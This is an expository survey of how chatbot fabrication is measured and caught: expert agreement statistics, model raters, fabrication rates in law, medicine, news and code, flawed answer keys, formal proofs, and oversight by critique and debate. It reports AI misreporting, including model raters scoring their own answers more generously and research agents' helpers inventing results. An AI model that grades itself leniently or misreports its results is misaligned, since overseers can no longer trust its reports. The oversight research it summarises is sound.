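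Experts may disagree most about the errors that carry the most weight. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages using shared criteria. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each described a consistent approach to such patients, but the approaches conflicted. One put safety first, while another cared more about keeping the person talking, so averaging their ratings would produce a score that none of them would agree with.

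Markers can agree much more easily on whether a court decision exists than on how to answer someone in distress. Still, organisers who use severity weights should define the levels by their consequences before marking starts, publish the unweighted counts as well, and check whether a reasonable change in the weights would alter the ranking.

### Agreement between experts

Two experts can agree often without sharing any judgement. If each flags 10% of claims at random, they will agree on 82% of them, mostly because both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa (κ) removes this agreement by chance:

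$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of claims on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two experts who agreed on 90% of these claims would have a κ of only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic idea of how often expert markers agree. Ten physicians independently marked answers from five small and mid-sized models to 200 medical questions, using reference answers. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of answers on average, with a mean κ of 0.612, which researchers usually call substantial. Raw agreement was highest (89.1%) for Gemma 3 4B, but only because nearly all of its answers were wrong. Its κ was lower than that of the larger Gemma model, on whose answers the physicians agreed 82.9%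 of the time.

Pairs of physicians marked another 3,600 questions and could not agree on about 15% of the answers. A tenth physician's vote resolved most of these, and the researchers left out the 2% of all answers that still had no majority. Organisers should therefore budget for a third expert from the start.

Random disagreements between raters largely cancel out over many answers, but a consistent difference in strictness does not. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, one clinician approved 52% of the answers and the other approved 70% of the same answers. If each had marked a different chatbot, and the chatbots were equally good, their scores would still have differed by 18 points. Every rater should therefore mark some answers from every system.

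### Whether a model can replace the expert rater

Careful checking took the postgraduates in the HALLUHARD study about an hour per answer, so many researchers now use a language model to mark answers. This works well for narrow factual checks. The verdicts of Fan and colleagues' automatic judge nearly always matched those of the two students on whether a reference was correct. They matched 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, an earlier checker that uses only search-result snippets. These percentages include agreement by chance.

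Results for whole answers are more mixed. Philipp and colleagues' best model rater, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict (κ = 0.694) nearly as well as a typical physician agreed with the majority of the other nine (κ = 0.709). In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two people used fixed criteria to mark answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. Their κ was 0.820 with each other, but only 0.69 and 0.64 with the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median κ of 0.78 between models and people across ten studies.

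Average agreement can hide faults that matter in an examination. Model raters are often lenient. The one in *BLUEX v2* mostly erred by giving credit that people withheld, and all four in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* approved more answers than the stricter clinician did. A lenient rater makes a chatbot's fabrication rate look lower than it is. Model raters can also favour their own answers. In the German study, four of five models marked their own answers more generously than models from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. A model rater should therefore come from a different family from the chatbot it marks.

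Model raters also rarely abstain when a question is beyond them. The typical physician in that study abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash never abstained. Adding more models did not help, since the best panel of five agreed with the physicians no better than Gemini 3 Flash did alone.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that the missing ingredient is the experts' reasoning. The paper comes from Forum AI, which builds automatic judges, and two of its authors also work at Stanford or the University of Washington. The team interviewed senior specialists about how they judge AI-written answers on news and politics, turned the interviews into written standards, and adjusted a model until it applied those standards as experts did. Two experts who had not helped write the standards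 then labelled new items, and a third settled their disagreements. Krippendorff's alpha (α), like κ, measures agreement beyond chance. The judge's F1 combines precision and detection rate.

| What they judged | Agreement between two experts (α) | Judge against the experts' verdict (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
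| Which way a slanted answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

These are good results, but the two columns use different scales, and F1 is not corrected for chance. They therefore don't support the paper's claim that the judge agrees with the experts as well as the experts agree with each other. The judge also did much better on single citations than on whole answers. When it combined its verdicts into a score for each answer's sourcing, the correlation with the experts' scores was only 0.37.

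Goldfarb and colleagues also report that two AI coding agents working without the experts' standards did far worse than the expert-guided judge. The judge had a κ of 0.79 for spotting problematic sources, while the agents had 0.30 and 0.03. But the agents had to invent their own scale without any labelled examples and could revise it only once. The experts' definition of a problematic source was also partly a matter of policy (it included all commercial content, for instance), which no model could have guessed. The comparison therefore shows that a judge needs to know the standard, but not that a model with the written standards and a good prompt would have failed.

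The paper does not test factual accuracy, which is its most important gap for an examination of fabrication. Goldfarb and colleagues list accuracy as one of their three standards for news, but say that it needs extra steps to extract and verify claims, and leave the results for later work. The best evidence for automatic fact-checking therefore still comes from narrower tests like HALLUHARD, and little evidence shows that a model can recognise shallow knowledge as an experienced lawyer would.

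Organisers can still use a model to reduce the expert's workload if they first score it on claims with known answers, as they would a person. Suppose it has the same rates as the expert in the earlier example and flags 114 of 1,000 claims. The expert looks up those 114 and a random sample of the 886 that the model passed. If the sample is 60 claims and all are sound, as many as 43 fabrications could remain among the 886. If the sample is 300 claims and all are sound, the limit falls to about nine.

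## Comparing fabrication and detection across fields

A field in which chatbots fabricate often can still be a fairly safe place to use them if the people who work there catch nearly everything. Suppose a chatbot fabricates 30% of its claims about case law and lawyers catch 90% of those, while it fabricates only 10% of its claims about drug doses but nurses catch just 20%. With *f* for the fabrication rate and *H* for the detection rate, the share of all claims that are fabricated and get past the reader is

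$$f(1 - H)$$

or 3% in law and 8% for the doses. These numbers are invented, because researchers have measured *f* in many fields but *H* in very few.

### How often chatbots fabricate

HALLUHARD is the most useful source for comparing fields because the same models answered questions in four of them. Fan and colleagues report these hallucination rates:

| Model | Law | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Programming |
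|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |

The first three columns count individual claims that the cited source doesn't support, though the claims may still be true. The programming column counts whole answers that use nonexistent packages or functions, so it leaves out code that runs but produces the wrong result.

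Without search, Opus and GPT-5.2 did roughly twice as badly on research and medicine as on law. This may have more to do with the questions than with the fields. One legal question asks whether a witness may repeat a mechanic's remark about a trip he planned to take, and a chatbot can support its answer with a federal rule of evidence that many web pages quote. A typical research question asks how survival analysis handles incomplete observations, and the chatbot has to name particular papers and report what they say. In their separate test with short questions about niche and invented items, Fan and colleagues saw no sign that hallucination depended on the field, though with 50 questions of each kind they could have missed a moderate difference.

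With search, Opus had a hallucination rate of about 30% in all four fields, while GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.8% to 52.6% and did not improve in law. Without search, changing only GPT-5.2's reasoning setting lowered its rate in law from 46.4% to 25.7%. A hallucination rate for law therefore means little unless the model and its settings are also reported.

#### Legal research tools

Lawyers can also buy tools that search a legal database before answering. One company advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations." In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims with just over 200 questions that they wrote or collected. They registered the questions publicly in advance and marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it misstated the law or falsely said that a source supported it.

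Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 17% of its answers and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated in about 17%, but it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, so nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. All three tools did better than GPT-4.

Many of the errors concerned real cases. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court had held. It also reported that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. A lawyer would see the second error at once but would have to read *Robers* to find the first. The tests took place in spring 2024, so the rates are out of date.

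#### News

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to assess AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists evaluated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them.

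That figure covers missing context, weak sourcing and slanted wording as well as factual errors. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of its sourcing. For accuracy alone, all four assistants had rates between 18% and 22%. Many of these errors were outdated facts. Copilot, for example, named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

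The quotation results come closest to a fabrication rate. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with a quotation, such as invented or altered words or the wrong speaker. When asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity produced two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere and reworded a third.

The BBC had run a similar test on its own six months earlier. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, although the first round had used paid versions of several assistants. EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, which would be useful because the models in this round are now more than a year old.

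#### Newer models

Some newer models still invent references when they cannot search. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi asked three chatbots for ten recent references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions, and told them not to fabricate (*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, 2026). Two specialists then looked up all 300 references without knowing which chatbot had produced each one. DeepSeek-V3 had invented 8% of its references outright, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%.

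*OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* gives results for still newer models on AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 expert-level questions from six fields, including law, health and software. GPT-5.5 had a "hallucination rate" of 85.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 36.2%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, which also include partly right answers and abstentions. A model with 60 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 abstentions would score 75%. The published figures pool the six fields, so they can't be used to compare one field with another.

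### How often people notice

#### Medicine

In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one doctor addressed all four.

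Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes errors in four AI-drafted messages to patients. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty messages unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

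None of the four errors was an invented fact or source, so the experiment measures how well doctors catch errors in general. The published summaries give no false-alarm rate, so d′ cannot be calculated. All the doctors worked from a draft, so the result also does not show how many would have missed the blood clot if they had written the reply themselves. Still, practising physicians did badly on familiar kinds of message. The *MedHalu* raters had an easier job because they only had to look for errors.

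People have done much better at correcting medical notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper suggests that omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. That could explain why Biro's doctors missed the blood clot, but not why at least 13 of them also missed a misspelled medicine.

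#### Programming

The best-known experiment with programmers is now mainly of historical interest. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir and colleagues had programmers compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.8% of the time, and 77.3% of those answers contained misinformation, so they chose a flawed ChatGPT answer in about 27% of comparisons.

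The preference rate doesn't measure detection, because someone may prefer an answer despite noticing a mistake in it. But Kabir and colleagues also found that the programmers in their study overlooked a lot of the misinformation. In interviews, the programmers said the answers were convincing because they were polite, thorough and written like a textbook.

#### Invented cases in court

Courts provide many examples of detected fabrication but no detection rate. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the court. When the judge asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had also generated. One decision supposedly came from the federal appeals court in Atlanta, whose clerk confirmed that the court had no such case. The judge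 called the legal analysis in that decision "gibberish" and fined the lawyers $5,000.

In this case, the opposing side searched for the decisions, the judge demanded their text, and the court that had supposedly issued one of them checked its records. An expert reading of the text came last and only confirmed what the searches had shown.

Detection can also come late. In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, the trial judge issued an order that relied on two nonexistent decisions. The wife pointed this out on appeal, and the appeals court vacated the order in 2025. By the end of that year, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected hundreds of court cases involving AI fabrications. His collection includes only fabrications that someone caught, so it cannot show what share lawyers and judges miss.

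#### Fields without a detection rate

In news, EBU measured the faults in the answers but did not test whether readers notice them. It cites a survey in which only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots said they found it easy to tell what was true, but that is their opinion of their own ability.

Invented references are more common in SSRN's working papers than in bioRxiv's preprints. This may be because chatbots invent more references in the social sciences and law than in biology, or because researchers in the social sciences and law use chatbots more or check the references less.

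### Why fields differ

If models guess about rarely mentioned facts, they should fabricate more in less-studied fields. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, tested this within one discipline. They had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one general and one on digital treatments, and then tried to find all 176 references.

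| Disorder | Amount of research | Invented references |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | High | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | Moderate | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | Low | 14 of 48 (29%) |

The low rate for depression fits the theory. But the rates for the other two disorders are nearly the same, although researchers have studied body dysmorphic disorder much less. Narrowing the topic had no consistent effect either. For binge eating, GPT-4o invented 46% of the references in the review of digital treatments and 17% in the general review. For body dysmorphic disorder, it invented 24% in the review of digital treatments and 32% in the general review. With only six reviews, a single bad one could have produced much of this pattern.

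Seifi and Seyfi's results are even less consistent. On high pressure inside the skull, GPT-5.3 invented seven of its ten references and Grok-4 none. On bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm, GPT-5.3 invented three and Grok-4 nine. If a topic's rarity alone caused fabrication, both models should have invented more references on the same topics. Seifi and Seyfi acknowledge that ten references per topic are too few to establish an order, but their results don't support ranking topics simply by how well known they are.

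Rarity also doesn't explain the worst results in news. Excluding sourcing, answers most often had significant problems when the question was whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war (48% of answers) or how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake (47%). Both stories were heavily covered, but the facts kept changing, and the assistants combined reports from different dates. Only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had such problems. Rarity probably matters more for details than for whole topics. Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles and function names appear all over the web, while a paper's findings and a function's behavior often appear only in the full text or documentation.

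#### A searchable register

Law, medicine and programming have registers where anyone can check whether a decision, article or software package exists. Chatbots with search can use them too, which should reduce invented sources but does not ensure that real ones are reported accurately. Legal tools with direct access to a register of real cases still misreported what the cases said, and sometimes made checking harder. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases, perhaps because the software removed citations to decisions marked as bad law but left the sentences in place. A lawyer who checked every citation in such an answer would not have checked the sentence most likely to be wrong.

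A register also helps only when someone has a reason to use it. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers looked up the cited decisions because they had to answer them. Peer reviewers have equally good registers of articles, but peer review has no opposing side that gains from exposing a false reference, and many invented references get through. I expect this difference in incentives to matter at least as much as the quality of the register, though no study has compared the two directly.

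#### Answers that can be run or proved

Programmers can detect a common kind of fabrication, an invented package or function, within seconds by running the code. To catch code that runs but does the wrong thing, they need a test with a known result. They may also judge the code without running it, as Kabir and colleagues' participants suggest. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check a formal proof, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem it proves is the intended one.

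Because code can be run, developers can train models on code that a program has checked, which might also reduce fabrication. The HALLUHARD results are mixed. Opus without search did best in programming, but DeepSeek's model had a much higher fabrication rate there than in law. The programming rates also fell as conversations went on, while those in the other fields rose. Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to the follow-up questions, which moved from building a whole program to fixing one function. Here too, the kind of question may matter more than the field.

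#### Time pressure and the cost of checking

Biro and colleagues suggest that doctors were less careful because of workload, burnout, and a tendency to relax when most drafts are sound. This is plausible, but they did not vary the workload or the share of faulty drafts, so their experiment cannot confirm it. Lack of time is not a complete explanation, because the lawyers in *Mata* had weeks to look up their cases after the airline's lawyers questioned them, and still filed invented text.

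The cost of checking can be compared with the cost of an error. If *p* is the chance that a citation is invented, *L* the loss if it is and nobody notices, and *C* the cost of looking it up, checking pays when

$$pL > C$$

If a false citation would take a lawyer 40 hours of repairs and hearings to resolve, and looking up a citation takes three minutes, checking is worthwhile when the chance that the citation is invented is above one in 800. Chatbots without search invent citations far more often than that, so a lawyer who skips the check probably underestimates the risk. One of the lawyers in *Mata* told the court that he had not realised ChatGPT could invent cases.

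Checking is less worthwhile when it means reading a source. Magesh and colleagues point out that long answers take much longer to verify, because each claim and citation needs its own check. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so Westlaw's also had more chances to contain an error. In medicine, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers who analysed 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors concluded that doctors may spend more time correcting an AI draft than they would writing the reply themselves. If so, doctors can save time only by checking less, which would help explain why so many of Biro's participants sent the drafts unchanged.

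The effort of checking therefore seems to be a better explanation for missed content failures than for missed reference failures. A reader who does not look up a case or a package is more likely to trust the chatbot too much than to lack the three minutes the search would take.

### The fields side by side

The last column gives the cheapest check that can settle whether the specific claim or source is sound.

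| Field | Evidence on fabrication | Evidence on detection | Cheapest decisive check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 17–33% of legal tools' answers in 2024 (Magesh and colleagues); 33% of claims by Opus 4.5 with search (Fan and colleagues) | Court cases in which someone noticed; no rate | Find the decision in a case-law database and read the cited passage |
| Medical advice | 29% of claims about guidelines by Opus 4.5 with search, 86% without (Fan and colleagues) | Doctors missed two-thirds of faulty drafts (PcMed Project) | Open the guideline at the cited recommendation; for a reply to a patient, reread the patient's message before the draft |
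| Scholarly references | 8–50% invented by three models without search (Seifi and Seyfi) | Invented references in published papers; no rate for readers | Search for the exact title and open the publisher's page |
| News | Significant problems in 12% of answers with quotations (EBU) | None | Open the linked report and search for the quoted words |
| Programming | Nonexistent code in 16% of GPT-5.2's answers with search, 32% without (Fan and colleagues) | Programmers overlooked many errors in 2023; no detection rate | Look up the package in the official registry, then run the code on a case with a known result |

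Programmers should look up an unfamiliar package before installing it, because anyone can register a name that chatbots tend to invent and publish malicious code under it. A working DOI does not prove that a reference exists, since 21 of the 33 DOIs attached to invented references in Linardon and colleagues' reviews led to real but unrelated articles.

The figures in the second column don't establish that chatbots are safer for news than for law, because they measure different things. The news figure covers only quotations, the legal figures cover whole answers or single claims, and the programming figures leave out faulty logic. The studies also used different models, some with search and some without. A single row can also hide large differences within a field. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026)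 scored 15 models' diagnoses from 0 to 2 and found an average of 0.95 in neurology but 0.65 in radiology. Those scores measure accuracy, not fabrication, but they show how much a result for "medicine" can depend on the specialty.

The two legal results show the problem most clearly, because Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from Magesh and colleagues. Lexis+ AI had a hallucination rate of 17% in 2024, while Opus 4.5 with search, a much newer model, had a rate of 33%. The lower rate doesn't show that the older tool was more reliable, because Fan and colleagues judged single claims from three-answer conversations, while Magesh and colleagues asked each question once and judged each answer as a whole. If the method can make this much difference with nearly the same questions, a similar gap between two fields in different studies may have nothing to do with the fields.

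## Examining a system that may know more than the examiner

The lawyer could correct the tractor answer because she understood hearsay better than the chatbot did. A mathematician reading a chatbot's proof of something nobody has proved before has no such advantage. If she finds no error, the proof may still contain a mistake that she can't see, and if she does find one, she may have misread a correct argument.

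In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. That is well above the scores of human specialists when the test was made. David Rein and colleagues published GPQA in 2023, and meant it to have questions that specialists could answer and clever outsiders could not, even with the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the original scores. Specialists who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after allowing for errors they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Guessing would have scored 25%.

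Comparing 96% with 65% probably flatters the model. Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both of the specialists checking them had answered correctly, so it leaves out many questions that are ambiguous or wrong. Even so, a rough calculation shows the problem for a rater. Suppose that a specialist is right on 65% of questions and a chatbot on 96%, and that their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the chatbot is

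$$\frac{0.96\times 0.35}{0.96\times 0.35+0.04\times 0.65}\approx 93\%$$

If this specialist marked every answer they disagreed with as wrong, most of those marks would be mistaken. Reading the chatbot's reasons first should help, because specialists can often recognise a good argument they would not have found themselves.

### Errors in the answer key

A written answer key protects against one examiner's mistakes, but it can contain errors of its own. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems by expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that the institute believed most of the flags were valid. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) described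 an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by a marketing agency, says that models' scores rose on the corrected set while their rankings stayed much the same, which would mean that the old key had counted some right answers as wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, had similar trouble. In July 2025 the research lab FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this element, each lasting less than a hundredth of a second, and chemists expect it to be a solid. Experts who reviewed a similar subset for the exam's organisers disputed about 18% of the answers.

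The way the organisers chose their questions probably made this worse. They generally accepted a question only if leading models failed to give the answer in the key, and models nearly always fail when the key is wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key, and models can answer 90% of the rest. The filter keeps nearly all of the 50 but only 95 of the 950 sound questions, so about a third of the final set has a wrong key. Anyone who builds a test from questions that a chatbot "fails" will have the same problem, and should have a second specialist answer each one without seeing the key.

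### Questions that the examiner has answered but not published

Examiners can stay ahead of a system by asking about something they have discovered but not yet published. The chatbot cannot have seen the answer, and the examiner has spent weeks or months learning where the difficulty lies. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) did this with ten questions from their own mathematical research, keeping the answers encrypted while others tested their systems on the questions. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the models the team tested, including GPT-5.2 Pro, confidently gave proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. OpenAI ran a newer internal model. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the company thought at least five of the model's proofs were probably right, but that one it had been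 confident about turned out to be wrong.

That first round had no formal grading. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) turned the exercise into a benchmark with four systems. The best got six or seven of ten new problems right, Howlett (2026) reported in June in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. In the third round, in October, each system had one attempt at each problem, and about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately without knowing which system had written each answer (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). Wrong answers lost marks, to discourage guessing.

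First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a program that combines several models, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. ProofCouncil's answers cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none. With ten problems, the gap between nine and seven could easily be chance, but the gap between seven and none is hard to explain by chance. The referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, a weakness that a single mark for correctness would not have shown.

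A referee who knows the answer still has to read the proof, because a system may reach the same result by another route. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) notes that in three problems of the second round, a system's argument differed from the known solution. The method is limited to problems that people have already solved. In the third round, those problems also needed a solution of 12 pages or less.

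#### Two unpublished papers on AI

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, applied the idea to research with no single right answer. They took the central question from each of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables no longer resemble its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and the open web to write a conference paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as referees.

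They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the ones the authors had started with. But they gave up each hypothesis after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, and settled for negative results. In the paper on tables, the agents claimed that no useful signal existed because a handful of signals had not worked. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy." When the researchers gave the same question to GPT-5.6 Sol, it produced a paper with many of the same weaknesses.

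The errors were closer to shallow knowledge than to fabrication. The agents could run an experiment correctly but did not recognise when it was too weak to settle the question. People who had worked on the same question for months were well placed to notice this. A search for fabrications would have missed most of these errors. The agents' helpers invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft.

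The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers who designed the experiment are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they disclose. The agents also could not abstain from submitting a paper. These are weaknesses, but the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to explain them. They would matter more if an agent had written a strong paper using a method that the authors had considered and dismissed. There were only two papers, and both developers have since released newer models, so the result is better evidence for the method than for what current systems can do.

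### What a formal proof leaves to check

Examiners can also hand part of the checking to a computer. Running a chatbot's code tests only the cases they try, but a formal proof covers every case. The theorem and its proof are written in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. If Lean accepts the proof, and the proof uses no added axioms and no "sorry" (the keyword that marks a gap), then the theorem as written in Lean is almost certainly true. Examiners can rely on this result without understanding the argument, which makes formal proof especially useful when the system may know more than they do.

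The formal theorem may still differ from the intended one. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. If someone translated it into Lean and forgot the word "positive", a chatbot could disprove the Lean version with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean would accept the disproof. This mistake is easy to see, but it may take a specialist to find one in the definition of a technical term.

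The formal proof may also differ from the one that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level example. The claim is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is −1 or more, which is true. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of it, which factorises the expression as

$$(x-1)(x+1)^2$$

and says that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, as setting *x* to 0 shows: the original expression gives 1 and the factorised one gives −1. The correct version is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Asked to write the argument in Lean, Astra used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the proof. A reader who saw only that the proof had passed might have concluded that the written argument was sound.

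Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in a much bigger result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a written proof together with a formal one in Lean. At one point, the written proof limits the size of a function by using four extra derivatives of another function (a derivative measures how fast something changes). The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it proves something weaker. At another point, the two proofs reach different limits by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code therefore does not verify the written proof, though they do not say that the written proof is wrong.

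The mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code is unlikely to be fatal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The formal proof is enough to show that the theorem is true, if it states the right theorem, but anyone who wants to use a step from the written version has to check that step separately.

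Lean also can't show that a result is new or important. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains, the model had found existing papers that solved them. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that the site's owner did not know of a solution. A formal proof of all ten would not have revealed the mistake, but a specialist who knew the literature could have caught it.

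### Dividing a long answer among specialists

When nobody has formalised a long argument, organisers can divide it into steps and give each step to someone who works on that topic. This brings in more knowledge than any one examiner has, but small doubts add up. If a proof has 100 steps, and a specialist's approval of each step is right 99% of the time, the chance that all 100 are sound is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$$

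assuming that the specialists' mistakes are independent. Someone also has to check that the steps fit together, since a specialist may correctly approve a step that relies on an assumption the previous one never established.

Mathematicians faced these limits long before chatbots. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, that depended on a huge computer calculation. A panel of 12 referees worked on it for years and reported being 99% certain the proof was correct but unable to check everything. Hales then led a team that completed a formal proof in 2014.

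Comparing independent runs can help the specialists decide which steps to check first, but it can't establish which version is right. In First Proof's third round, each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, but no system solved all ten, so an examiner without the answers would have had to choose between conflicting attempts.

### Criticism and debate by other models

An examiner who cannot find an error unaided may recognise it when a second model points it out. In an early test published in 2022 by William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a model. A critique gives the examiner a particular place to check, but a model can invent flaws just as easily as it can invent court decisions.

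In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a debate in which two models argue for opposing answers and respond to each other in front of a human judge. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

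These judges could have understood the story but weren't given it, and they could trust quotations from it because a program had checked them. In another experiment from 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker models to judge debates between stronger ones. Debate helped when the judge had no access to a text, but the results were mixed on subjects such as mathematics, where the judge had the whole question and lacked only skill. So the best early results don't establish that debate works when the judge lacks skill, which is the gap that matters here.

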